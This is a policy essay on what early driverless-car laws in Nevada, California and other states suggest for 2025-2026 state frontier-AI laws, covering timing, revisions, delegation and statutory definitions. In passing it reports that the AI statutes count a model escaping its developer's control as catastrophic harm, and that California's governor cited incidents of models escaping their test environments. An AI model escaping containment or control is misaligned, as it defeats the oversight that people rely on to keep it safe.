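# What Early Driverless-Car Laws Teach About Regulating Frontier AI Before Deployment

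## How states came to regulate driverless cars and frontier AI in advance

Nevada passed the first American state law on driverless cars in 2011, when the cars were prototypes and no company sold rides in them. Florida, California and the District of Columbia followed in 2012, and Michigan in 2013. In September 2025, California enacted the first state law on frontier AI models, and New York and Illinois have since enacted their own. These laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, an amount that only the best-funded developers can afford.

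Both groups of laws consist largely of anticipatory provisions, meaning rules that legislators write before a product is in ordinary use. That definition fits the driverless-car laws literally but applies more loosely to the AI laws, because people already use frontier models every day. The next, more capable model is still to come, as is the kind of harm the AI statutes address, such as a model giving real help to someone building a biological weapon.

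### The first driverless-car laws

Nevada's Assembly Bill 511 (AB 511) passed the Assembly by 36 votes to 6 and the Senate by 20 to 1 in June 2011. That month, the legal scholar Ryan Calo wrote in *Nevada Governor Signs Driverless Car Bill Into Law* that he knew of no law against driverless cars, and that AB 511 appeared to be the first law to officially allow them.

The act left most of the rules to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The department had to write minimum safety standards, provide for testing and restrict the tests to particular areas, according to the passage reprinted in *Nevada’s Autonomous Car Law* (Blackman, 2012). It also had to create a special driver's license endorsement for people who would operate autonomous cars, according to *Research Brief on Autonomous Vehicles* (Stinnesbeck, 2017), a summary for Nevada's legislators. Calo warned that the standards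 could take a long time, noting that Japan had been promising standards for personal robots for years and had released none.

Even if nothing prohibited driverless cars, there was reason to pass a law, because their legal status was unclear. The Florida House of Representatives' *Final Bill Analysis* (2012) calls Nevada the only jurisdiction in the world where operating such cars on public roads was legal, but a few lines later it records a finding that Florida did not prohibit the testing or operation of autonomous technology on public roads. These statements are hard to reconcile. A company could take the traffic code's silence as permission, but it could not be sure that a police officer or a court would agree.

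California law was also silent on driverless cars. The California Senate Rules Committee's *Bill Analysis* (2012) noted that the existing code had many rules on operating vehicles but did not require a person to drive them. Michigan had a narrower problem. The state issued special plates for road tests only to vehicle manufacturers, so any other company had to work with a manufacturer or test on private grounds, as the Michigan Legislature's *Senate Bill 169 (as enacted)* explains.

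The states took different approaches. Florida's House passed House Bill 1207 by 112 votes to none, and the governor approved it on April 13, 2012. The act let anyone with a valid driver license operate an autonomous vehicle. Companies testing these vehicles had to keep a human operator in the car who could intervene, and had to show $5 million in insurance or an equivalent bond. The act also protected the original carmaker from lawsuits over defects that arose when someone else converted its car to drive itself.

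California was more cautious about ordinary use. Senate Bill 1298 (SB 1298) passed its final state Senate vote 33 to 0, and the governor signed it on September 25, 2012, according to the California Legislature's *Complete Bill History* (2012). The California Legislature's *SB 1298* (2012) separates testing from other uses. A company could test if it had the same $5 million in cover that Florida required and put a licensed driver it chose in the driver's seat, watching the road and able to take over immediately. For any other use, it had to apply to the DMV and certify that the car had certain features, including a recorder that saved sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision.

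SB 1298 also covered cars with nobody inside. The DMV could impose extra requirements on them, had to hold public hearings on the rules, and had to notify the Legislature when a manufacturer applied. No approval could take effect until 180 days after the application. The Legislature set up this procedure before it could describe the product, and gave the DMV a little over two years, until January 1, 2015, to write the detailed regulations.

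The District of Columbia passed a much shorter law, the Autonomous Vehicle Act of 2012, in December of that year. It took effect on April 23, 2013, after review by Congress (D.C. Council, 2013). The law originally allowed an autonomous vehicle on public roads if it had a manual override and a driver in the control seat, ready to take control "at any moment" (D.C. Council, *Code of the District of Columbia*, 2013). It made no separate provision for testing. Michigan's governor approved that state's main act on December 20, 2013 (Michigan Legislature, *2013 PA 0231*, 2013). The act allowed road tests by automakers and "upfitters", firms that install self-driving equipment in other companies' cars. A person still had to sit in the driver's seat during tests (ClickOnDetroit, *Michigan governor signs bills allowing driverless vehicles in state*, 2013).

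Legislators had little evidence about driverless cars. The Florida staff cited an October 2010 newspaper article on Google's self-driving cars and a recorded talk by Sebastian Thrun, the engineer who led Google's project. California's Legislature found that developers had operated such cars safely on the state's roads "in recent years". These cars could handle real traffic, but they were research vehicles with an employee behind the wheel to correct them.

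Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a paid ride service with nobody at the wheel to the general public around Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020, more than nine years after Nevada's law. In California, autonomous vehicles have carried passengers since 2021, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), and by September 2025 Waymo was making over a million passenger trips a month there. California's DMV issued regulations for testing with a driver in 2014. Its regulations for testing and deployment without a driver took effect on April 2, 2018, more than three years after the date in SB 1298, and the department overhauled the whole set on April 28, 2026.

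Other states followed quickly. Stinnesbeck counted 21 states, plus the District of Columbia, with some autonomous-vehicle law by November 2017, and at least 41 that had considered one. Some of the 21 had only commissioned a study, so the movement was less uniform than the count suggests. *Autonomous Vehicles*, an undated summary by Urbanism Next, puts the figure at 29 states and the District.

States are still legislating on driverless cars. Lawmakers in 25 states introduced 67 bills in 2025, according to Route Fifty's *With more self-driving cars on the road, states put more rules* (2025), and Arizona, Louisiana, Montana, Nevada and the District enacted some. Much of this legislation updates older laws with new definitions. The second step can take a long time. The District was one of the first places to legislate, but its councilmembers introduced the D.C. Council's *Autonomous Vehicle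 Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026* (2026) only in May 2026.

### Levels of automation, and who regulates what

Engineers use the six levels of a standard called J3016 to describe how much of the driving a system does. The standard comes from SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers.

| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or intervenes for a moment, as in emergency braking | Drives |
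| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Supervises all the time |
| 3 | Drives in set conditions | Need not watch, but must take over on request |
| 4 | Drives in set conditions and reaches a safe stop by itself if something fails | Nothing, within those conditions |
| 5 | Drives wherever a human driver could | Nothing |

The "set conditions" are the roads, weather, speeds and hours for which the developer has designed the system. Engineers call them the operational design domain. Waymo's taxis operate at level 4. The important legal distinction is between level 2, where a human supervises and remains the driver, and the levels above it. SAE published the scale in January 2014, after all five of the early laws had passed, so their drafters had to define the cars in their own words. The District has since rewritten its definition,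 which in the D.C. Council's current *Code of the District of Columbia* refers to levels 3 to 5.

In the United States, the federal government traditionally regulates vehicles, while states regulate drivers and roads. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. Under a system called self-certification, manufacturers declare that their cars meet these standards, and no official tests each model first. States license drivers, register cars, require insurance and write traffic rules.

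California's SB 1298 followed this division between state and federal authority. It required test drivers to hold the proper class of license and manufacturers to carry insurance, both ordinary matters of state law. For the car's design, it required certification that the technology met federal standards. But a self-driving car does not fit neatly into this division because the driver is now part of the vehicle, so a state that sets conditions for the driver is also setting them for a piece of equipment.

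Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law, or state law overrides local law. From the start, Florida and California both included clauses that gave NHTSA's regulations precedence over their own in a conflict. But NHTSA's 2016 and 2017 guidelines were voluntary, and the bills then in Congress to limit state powers had not become law, so in the early years the states largely regulated driverless cars on their own.

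### From a veto to three frontier-AI laws

State regulation of frontier AI began with a failed California bill, Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), by Senator Scott Wiener. It would have placed obligations on AI developers, the companies that supply their computing power, and auditors. Its "kill switch" provision would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Industry objected strongly, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier-AI rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, reports that Newsom then commissioned a report from outside experts. They delivered it in June 2025 and recommended transparency as a foundation. Wiener then returned with a lighter bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

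Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that the act is meant to let AI companies design their own methods of managing risk, since they have much of the expertise, while requiring them to disclose the evidence and giving government bodies the means to check it. The act is also meant to produce information for later laws. These aims are more modest than those of SB 1047 or California's 2012 autonomous-vehicle law, which required the DMV's approval before any general use of an autonomous vehicle.

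New York adopted nearly the same text as California but started from a different bill. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act passed the state Senate in June 2025, before SB 53 became law, and its definitions, duties and penalties differed from those in the Californian bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan report in *The new frontier* that the amendment followed in January 2026, became law in March and brought New York into line with California.

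Illinois began from the shared model. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026, and told the audience that Congress and the president should pass something similar (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, WGLT).

The three laws share a template, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*. The heavier duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. In Illinois the framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the company treats a risk as serious, its review before a model's release, and its protection of the model's weights,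 the numbers that training produces and that a thief could use to run a copy.

The second part of the template is a transparency report, which the company files before it deploys a new or substantially changed model. The third is a duty to report critical safety incidents to the state. Illinois allows 72 hours, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. All three states define "catastrophic" in almost the same way, as a single incident in which a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one of a few listed ways, such as by assisting with weapons or escaping its developer's control.

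The California and Illinois laws also protect whistleblowers, employees who report dangers at their own company. New York's law does not. Illinois's protections go furthest and include an anonymous internal channel through which employees must receive monthly updates on their complaints. Illinois is also the only one of the three states to require a yearly independent audit of whether a developer complies with the law. Legislators in California and New York considered requiring outside evaluation but dropped it. California legislators added the requirement to SB 53 in July 2025, but the final text two months later omitted it.

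The early car laws were similar mainly in requiring a human at the controls. Each state drafted its own, and they otherwise varied a good deal. The three states' AI laws are nearly identical, which saves developers some trouble, and Davis Wright Tremaine regards the result as a national standard in practice. But if the template contains a mistake, all three states have adopted it.

### Where the state AI laws stood in December 2026

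In October, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, still listed only these three states. Connecticut is a partial fourth. Governor Ned Lamont signed Senate Bill 5 on May 27, 2026 (Faegre Drinker, *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation*, 2026). The act has 39 sections on matters from companion chatbots to hiring software (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 5 in Five*). Its frontier provisions concern whistleblowers and use the same threshold of 10^26 operations, which Hunton's *Connecticut signs comprehensive AI bill into law* compares with California's.

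Massachusetts could go further than any of them. In July 2026 its Senate added to an economic development bill a requirement that outside experts review leading developers' models for catastrophic risk at least once every 120 days. The findings would be public, but the state could not use them to halt development (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). The House version has no such provision. As of December 3, negotiators from the two chambers had not agreed, and the bill dies unless both chambers pass a common text by January 5, 2027 (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). Michigan's House Bill 4668 would also require outside audits, but CSIS judged in June that it was not close to final approval.

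California has started adding to its own law. Governor Newsom recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organizations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. On November 18, 2026, his administration recommended much stronger measures. Under these recommendations, summarized in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline safety standards itself, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

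None of this is law yet. With the shutdown proposal, the governor's office has revived a version of the kill switch in SB 1047, two years after vetoing that bill. The proposal follows what the office describes as dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments. As recently as June, CSIS had observed that the kill switch had lost support and that none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan contained one. Congress could still override all of these state efforts. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a Senate draft would do so.

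### The question, and four verdicts

Ziosi and colleagues say legislators face an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too soon may entrench policies that do not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. They expect California's early choices to shape how it manages AI risk for years.

Real driverless cars have arrived since the first laws on them were written, so we can check whether early rules become entrenched. The question is which provisions written in advance worked, which did not, and what that implies for the matching parts of the frontier-AI laws.

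Four verdicts cover the possible outcomes:

- A provision *held up* if it is still in force and officials use it as the legislature intended.
- It was *revised* if a legislature or an agency rewrote it.
- It went *unused* if nobody ever applied it in practice.
- It is *locked in* if it remains in force although it rests on early assumptions that favor some firms over others.

Michigan's old rule on test plates would have been a clear case of lock-in if the state had not changed it in 2013. The rule was written on the assumption that only carmakers would build self-driving cars, and it put every other developer at a disadvantage. A rule that was later revised did not necessarily fail, since a legislature that orders an agency to write rules for an unfinished product should expect them to change. An emergency power may also go unused because no emergency occurred, which does not make it useless.

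The AI laws are too new to judge by their own results. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. New York's amended act and the first duties under Illinois's act take effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's framework and audit requirements begin a year later.

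## When to legislate, and how long first laws last

Ziosi and colleagues describe a choice between acting too early and acting too late on frontier AI. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, the British researcher who set it out in *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. He argued that a government can still control a technology early on, but knows too little about the possible harm to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote him on what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". The law article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that governments know so little early on because young technologies keep changing, and their effects show only once people deploy them widely and build other things around them.

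Genus and Stirling complain that many who cite Collingridge's dilemma ignore the rest of his work. He also proposed ways to cope with the dilemma, such as preferring decisions that are easy to correct and keeping several technical options open. They add that when decision-makers lack knowledge of a new technology, knowing about similar decisions may be enough to avoid the big mistakes. This is why it makes sense to study driverless-car laws before writing AI laws.

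If Collingridge was right, a legislature that acts early should make mistakes out of ignorance, and one that acts late should find change slow and expensive. California has the best chronological record for checking this, because a single section of its Vehicle Code has governed driverless cars since 2012.

### California's timetable

SB 1298 left most of the detail to the DMV. The department could set whatever testing, equipment and performance standards it thought necessary for safety. It could also limit the number of vehicles on the road, create new licenses for their operators and write the rules for revoking a permit.

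| Step | Date | Time since SB 1298 became law |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1298 becomes law | September 25, 2012 | – |
| DMV adopts rules for testing with a driver | May 19, 2014 | 1 year 8 months |
| Deadline for all the rules | January 1, 2015 | 2 years 3 months |
| Rules for driverless testing and deployment take effect | April 2, 2018 | 5 years 6 months |
| Light delivery vehicles become eligible | December 16, 2019 | 7 years 3 months |
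| First deployment permit | December 23, 2020 | 8 years 3 months |
| Heavy trucks become eligible | April 28, 2026 | 13 years 7 months |

The DMV divided its rulemaking into a testing phase and a deployment phase (California DMV, *Summary of Draft Autonomous Vehicles Deployment Regulations*, 2015). It finished the testing rules seven months early, and companies could test under them from September 2014 (Baron, *Self-driving cars with no in-vehicle backup driver get OK*, 2018). The testing rules were easier to write because a trained employee would sit at the wheel and the DMV did not have to decide whether the car could drive.

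Before it could allow deployment, California's DMV had to work out how it would know whether a driverless car was safe, Pritchard reported in *California misses deadline for complicated driverless car rules* (2014). He called it a rare case of the law getting ahead of a technology. The department pointed out that there were no federal safety standards for these cars and no independent organizations that tested them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DMV delays rules for driverless cars as it seeks more input* (2014). By November 2015 Google was losing patience, The Christian Science Monitor's *Google is ready for self-driving cars, but is the DMV?* reported.

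The driverless rules came 39 months after the deadline. About 26 of those months passed before the DMV began the official procedure by publishing its formal proposal on March 10, 2017, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2018). The procedure, which included a public hearing and two rounds of revision, took a little under 13 months. It took about as long for the 2026 rules. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, the DMV issued a first draft in August 2024, made its formal proposal on April 25, 2025, and finished a year and three days later. These cases suggest that an agency in California needs about a year to change a rule once it knows what the rule should be, though there are only two of them.

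Because the driverless rules were late, the Legislature had to pass a special act when a public agency in Contra Costa County wanted to test shuttles with no driver, steering wheel or pedals in 2016. The act covered only that project and limited it to a business park and a former naval weapons station. But the delay probably did little to hold back commercial service. Companies kept testing with drivers in the meantime. Seven were doing so at the end of 2014 (Pritchard) and 30 by September 2017 (committee papers in CalMatters' *SB 145*, 2017). Even after the driverless rules took effect, no company held a deployment permit for almost 33 months. Nuro, which makes delivery vehicles, received the first (Nuro, 2020), and Waymo and its competitor Cruise received theirs in September 2021 (California DMV, 2021).

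Trucks had to wait much longer, although SB 1298 contained no weight limit. The DMV chose to exclude vehicles above 10,000 pounds and could lift the exclusion without a new act. It did so eight years after the first driverless rules (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). By October 23, 2026, the department's list of companies with permits to test with a driver included the truck developers Aurora, Kodiak and PlusAI (California DMV, 2026). An agency can take years to change a rule, even though a rule may be easier to change than a statute.

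### The 180-day wait

The Legislature itself repealed one part of SB 1298 much sooner. That part required notifying the Legislature of each driverless application and waiting 180 days before an approval took effect. Senator Alex Padilla, who wrote the bill, presented the idea to an Assembly committee in 2012. IT World Canada reported that the delay would give legislators time to consult on each application.

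In a statement published by Digital Dealer as *Google's Driverless Car Law Poses Threat to Californians' Safety and Privacy* (2012), the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog called this too weak because Google would not need the Legislature's final approval before selling the cars. The group had a point, because legislators had given themselves six months' warning but no vote. To stop an approval, they would have had to pass a new law within that time.

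On January 17, 2017, Senator Jerry Hill, a Democrat who represented part of Silicon Valley, introduced SB 145 to remove both requirements. He had voted for the 2012 law, SB 1298, as a member of the Assembly, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's roll call. In his office's *Senator Hill Introduces Bill to Help Accelerate Deployment of Self-Driving Cars* (2017), he argued that the law did not specify what the Legislature should do during the 180 days, if anything, and that the Legislature could oversee the program through hearings and the budget. He also argued that companies that complied with the DMV's rules should not then have to wait half a year. In a statement to committees, he warned that California could fall behind Michigan and Florida.

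Legislative staff largely agreed. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 145* (2017) explains that the wait was meant to keep the Legislature informed, and calls it an unnecessary impediment because no one had to do anything during it. Senate staff could not see what the delay was for, since by 2017 the DMV had a draft application process that contained all the safety conditions. The pause had been a reasonable precaution in 2012, when nobody knew what the DMV's review would contain.

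The companies that stood to benefit supported the bill. Waymo, two associations of carmakers, the Self-Driving Coalition for Safer Streets and the technology lobby TechNet registered in favor. So did some groups outside the industry, including the Society for the Blind, Fathers Against Drunk Driving and a union of domestic workers. No organization registered against it. On September 15, 2017, the bill passed the Assembly by 76 votes to 2 and the Senate by 38 to none, according to LegiScan's *CA SB145* (2017), and the governor signed it on October 12.

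The California Legislature's *SB-145 Autonomous vehicles* (2017) replaced the old wait, which would have applied to every application, with a single delay. The DMV had to post a public notice when it adopted its driverless rules and could not approve any application for the next 30 days. SB 145 also removed a clause that would have kept the act from changing who could operate these cars until 120 days after the DMV adopted its rules.

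The 180-day wait therefore went unused. The Legislature repealed it after five years and 17 days, before any company could apply. Even if it had stayed in force, it might not have delayed anyone much. The state approved the driverless rules on February 26, 2018, so under the old text the 120 days would have ended on June 26. A company that applied that day could have had its approval take effect on December 23, 2018, exactly two years before Nuro received the first deployment permit. The wait also ran from the date of application, so it would have delayed a later applicant only if the DMV decided in under 180 days.

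The wait's effect on driverless testing is less clear. Senate staff thought the wait covered applications to test without a driver, while Assembly staff thought it covered only commercial use. If the Senate staff were right, Waymo's October 2018 permit for driverless testing might have come a couple of months later.

For five days in September 2017, SB 145 would also have deleted the core of the 2012 act, the requirement that a company complete enough testing to satisfy the DMV that its cars were safe. According to an Assembly analysis, Hill's reason was that judging vehicle safety was properly NHTSA's job. His amendments of September 12 restored the requirement. Reopening a statute to fix a small mistake also creates a chance to rewrite the rest of it, often late in the session and with few people watching.

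On this evidence, Collingridge was right about early ignorance but too pessimistic about correction. The Legislature removed the wait in under nine months with almost no dissent, but that change relaxed a rule, and the industry wanted it. California has been slower to add requirements. San Francisco's transportation authority complained in January 2023 that stalled driverless cars were obstructing its streets. The Legislature passed an act on the problem in 2024, and the DMV's full set of rules followed in April 2026, more than three years after the complaint. The two changes differ a lot in size, so the comparison is rough, but it fits Collingridge's view that control becomes harder once a technology has established companies and customers behind it.

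### Nevada rewrote its law and Britain waited

The Nevada Legislature normally meets only in odd-numbered years, and it revised its pioneering act at the next session, two years later. Senate Bill 313 of 2013 added insurance and other conditions for testing. That version lasted four years, until Assembly Bill 69 of 2017 changed the definitions and allowed fully autonomous vehicles to operate with no human inside.

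Britain did most of its policy work before passing its main driverless-car law. It passed a short act on insurance for automated vehicles in 2018, and that year the government asked the official law-reform bodies, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, to review all the law on such vehicles. They made their final recommendations in January 2022. Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024, and ministers are still bringing it into force. In 2025 the government set a target of finishing in the second half of 2027.

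If it meets that target, Britain will have taken about nine years from the start of the review to a working system, while California took five and a half years from its first statute to its driverless rules. Even after the extra study, Britain's 2024 act still delegates much of the technical detail to later regulations. By the time it passed, driverless cars had been carrying passengers in California for about three years. California's early law does not fully explain that, since many of the companies were based there and would have wanted to test near their engineers anyway.

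A British minister writing the regulations can at least draw on the American record of stalled cars, crashes and suspended permits. Nevada's legislators had no such record in 2011, and they dealt with that by legislating again later. This was easy because the act was small and only a few companies used it.

### The shorter timetable of frontier AI

New York rewrote its frontier-AI law even faster than Nevada rewrote its driverless-car law. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), lawmakers introduced the amendment on January 6, 2026, the second chamber passed it on March 11, and Governor Hochul, who had negotiated it, signed it on March 27. The version of the RAISE Act that she had signed in December lasted 98 days, and no company ever had to comply with it.

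Like California's 180-day wait, the first RAISE Act went unused before legislators revised it. By 2017, California's legislators had seen the DMV's draft rules and could judge whether the wait still served a purpose. But New York's legislators had no new evidence about how their act worked, and they changed it largely to match California's SB 53. Their revision is evidence of how states coordinate, not that the first version had failed.

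AI companies release new models much faster than legislatures can put laws into effect. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 and its successor, Fable 5.2, on November 9, as its announcements "Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5" (June 2026) and "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (November 2026) record. At that rate of one release every five months:

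- New York's 54 weeks between first signature and the effective date, January 1, 2027, are long enough for two further releases.
- Illinois's yearly audits, which begin in January 2028, almost 18 months after Governor Pritzker signed the act, come after three.
- A delay like that of California's driverless rules, five and a half years from statute to regulation, would span 13.

These figures overstate the problem in one way, because a new release does not necessarily make a rule obsolete. The main duties in the state AI laws apply to each new model. For example, a developer has to publish a transparency report for its next model, whatever that model can do. Rules that name a particular test or a fixed amount of computing are more likely to become outdated.

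The figures understate the problem in one respect. California could

 wait to write its rules for driverless cars because the cars were late too, and the law barred them from the road without a human driver in the meantime. Neither New York nor Illinois holds back frontier models until its law takes effect. SB 53 fills part of the gap, since it has applied to the same large developers since January 2026, but it doesn't require independent audits. Illinois has chosen to give companies and auditors time to prepare for audits, which leaves several generations of models unaudited under its law.

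### Delegation, sunset clauses and scheduled review

Delegation to an agency is the remedy with the longest record. The DMV used its rulemaking power under SB 1298 to make or change rules in 2014, 2018, 2019 and 2026 without needing a new statute. But the act set no consequence for a missed deadline. It also left unclear what companies could do in the meantime, so the Contra Costa project needed its own law. A legislature that delegates should decide what happens if the agency is late.

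New York has similarly delegated part of its AI law. Wiley reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can issue regulations, including additional reporting and publication requirements. If a New York agency needs about a year for a formal rule, as California's DMV did, the office could still respond within two or three model releases. It may need longer if it must first work out what to require, which took the DMV most of its time.

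A sunset clause ends a provision automatically unless the legislature renews it. SB 1298 had no sunset clause, but California used them for small driverless pilots. The special permissions for Contra Costa and for a transit authority in the Livermore area were to lapse 180 days after the DMV's rules for driverless testing came into operation, according to CalMatters. A later bill for a pilot in Sacramento set a fixed date of June 1, 2020. The first design was better suited to an uncertain timetable, because a fixed date requires legislators to guess how fast the technology and the agency will move. The DMV was more than three years late, and the pilots kept their permission for as long as they needed it.

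The same design would have suited the 180-day wait. If SB 1298 had ended the wait once the DMV adopted its driverless rules, the Legislature would not have needed SB 145, and nobody would have had an occasion to delete the safety requirement. Sunset clauses are riskier for a law's main protections, because companies that dislike a duty can end it by blocking its renewal instead of having to win a vote to repeal it.

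Scheduled review is milder, because the rule stays in force during the review. A 2017 federal bill would have required the Secretary of Transportation to review a rule on safety certifications for automated vehicles every five years, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Section-by-Section Comparison of House and Senate Autonomous Vehicle Bills* (2017). Congress never enacted it. Five years might have been tolerable for cars, but a frontier AI developer releasing at Anthropic's 2026 pace would make twelve releases in that time.

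New York's review comes sooner. From January 2028, its new office must report to the governor and the legislature on safety incidents, with any recommendations for updating the act. This improves on California's old notice requirement, under which legislators learned only that an application had arrived. But the first report will cover a single year, and only serious events, such as a loss of control that injures someone, count as critical safety incidents under the act. The office may therefore have very few cases from which to judge whether the law needs changing.

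## Deciding which vehicles and which models a law covers

A duty to test, report or publish applies only to the products that a law's definitions cover, so early legislators had to define a self-driving car before anyone had finished building one. Nevada has written three definitions since 2011, and each rewrite corrected a fault in the previous wording.

### Nevada's three definitions

The 2011 act defined an autonomous vehicle by its equipment. In the text that Blackman reprints, such a vehicle uses "artificial intelligence, sensors and global positioning system coordinates to drive itself" without a human's active intervention. Under the act, sensors include cameras, lasers and radar, and artificial intelligence means the use of computers to make a machine "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings".

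While Nevada's bill was still before the legislature, Calo (2011) called its definition of autonomous vehicles "unclear, even circular" in *Nevada Bill Would Pave The Road To Autonomous Cars*. He pointed out that many cars already had some autonomous features, and that legislators surely did not mean to make the state test and certify a self-parking Lexus. Listing the equipment could also make the definition too narrow. A car that found its position with lasers and a stored map instead of satellites could do the same driving but arguably fall outside the act.

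Nevada's DMV dealt with the Lexus problem before the legislature did. Its *Adopted Regulation of the Department of Motor Vehicles* (2012) did not count a car as autonomous for having driver aids such as parking assistance, adaptive cruise control or lane keeping, unless the car could also carry out all the mechanical operations of driving without a person actively controlling or continuously monitoring it.

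In 2013 the legislature wrote a similar test into the statute and dropped the list of equipment. The Nevada Legislature's *Autonomous technology defined* (2014) covers technology that can drive a car "without the active control or monitoring of a human operator". It excludes the same driver aids unless they, alone or in combination, let the car drive without that control or monitoring. A carmaker therefore could not avoid the law by calling its self-driving system a bundle of driver aids.

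Nevada's new wording defined an autonomous vehicle as one that needs no monitoring, but the Nevada Legislature's *Testing autonomous vehicle* (2014) required a human operator to monitor the car during a test. Read literally, the test rules did not apply to prototypes that still needed monitoring, which are the kind of car that companies test.

Nevada's third definition, from 2017, uses SAE's levels of automation. The Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 482A* (2026) defines an autonomous vehicle as one with a driving system "designed to function" at level 3, 4 or 5. A prototype can meet this definition while it still makes mistakes, because the test is now what its makers designed it to do.

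By adopting the standard, the legislature gave up some control over its own law. SAE is a private body with unelected engineers on its committees, and it has changed the standard since 2017. The April 2021 edition, which replaced one from June 2018, kept the six levels but added new terms and corrected others, according to Open Road Law Blog's *SAE updates J3016 standard for automated driving systems with more clarity* (2021).

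SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists a clearer distinction between levels 3 and 4 among the main changes. Nevada allows a car to drive with nobody inside only if it is at level 4 or 5. If the state automatically adopted each new edition, SAE's committee could change which cars qualify without any vote in Nevada.

Nevada avoided this by naming the edition of September 30, 2016 and letting its DMV approve a later one by regulation. The state decides whether to adopt a new edition, but it may have to work with a text that SAE has replaced. California's earlier deployment rule, in the California DMV's *California Code of Regulations* (2018), allowed for automatic updates by referring to the SAE standard "as may be revised". The department's 2026 definition names only the April 2021 edition.

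### Uber's supervised cars in San Francisco

California's law had the same gap as Nevada's. SB 1298 defined autonomous technology as able to drive "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator", but it required test drivers to monitor the car. Bryant Walker Smith, a fellow at Stanford Law School, wrote in *Uber must follow California's laws* (Robohub, 2016) that he had pointed out the problem when Nevada drafted its regulations, and again when California modeled its statute on them.

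On December 14, 2016, Uber started offering rides in San Francisco in Volvos that drove themselves while an employee sat at the wheel. It had no testing permit. This was deliberate, as Uber had been discussing the cars with the California DMV since September, according to The Drive's *Emails Show Uber Argued With CA DMV for Months*.

That same day, the department ordered Uber to stop. Its chief counsel, Brian Soublet, argued in a letter reprinted in Etopia News' *DMV chief counsel warns Uber about operating self-driving cars* (2016) that Uber was clearly testing, because the company had described the service as a way to improve its technology. Twenty companies already had permits, covering 130 cars and more than 480 test drivers. Soublet added that the launch would have been legal if Uber had obtained a permit first.

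Uber's case rested on the wording of the statute. In *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco*, Levandowski argued that the company's cars needed monitoring at all times and so were not autonomous vehicles under California law. He compared them to cars with Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that customers used around the Bay Area without a permit. He said he had asked the DMV what made Uber's technology different and had received no answer. In Consumer Watchdog's *Defying California, Uber Won’t Stop Self-Driving Cars*, he asked what a car must do to become fully autonomous: "Is it being able to make sharp turns?"

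Two days after the launch, the state attorney general's office threatened to seek a court order in a letter to Uber (Neri and Tigno, 2016, *'Department of Motor Vehicles' Communication to Uber*). On December 21, the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars because their papers did not mark them as test vehicles, and Uber took the cars off the streets (Los Angeles Times, 2016). By March, Uber had agreed to apply for a permit (Fortune, 2017). The DMV won without a court order by using its ordinary power over registration, which every car on a public road needs, so no judge ever ruled on the definition.

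Smith thought Uber's argument was "textually plausible but contextually untenable". If it were right, California's testing rules would not have applied to any test cars, because they all needed a person to monitor them. He concluded that legislators must have meant to include cars that a company hopes to make autonomous.

That is a convincing answer to Uber, but the comparison with Tesla is harder to dismiss. Smith distinguished the companies by what they called their cars and why the cars were on the road. Uber called its cars self-driving and ran them to develop the technology, while Tesla's customers were mostly trying to get somewhere. These are reasonable grounds for treating the companies differently, but they have little to do with the danger to pedestrians. Smith himself expected testing and ordinary use to become harder to tell apart as carmakers updated their software remotely.

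California's DMV closed most of the gap with its 2018 testing rules. According to the old wording shown in the DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), these rules defined a test vehicle as one that drives itself but needs a test driver or remote operator to supervise it continuously. A car was therefore still a test vehicle when an employee monitored it.

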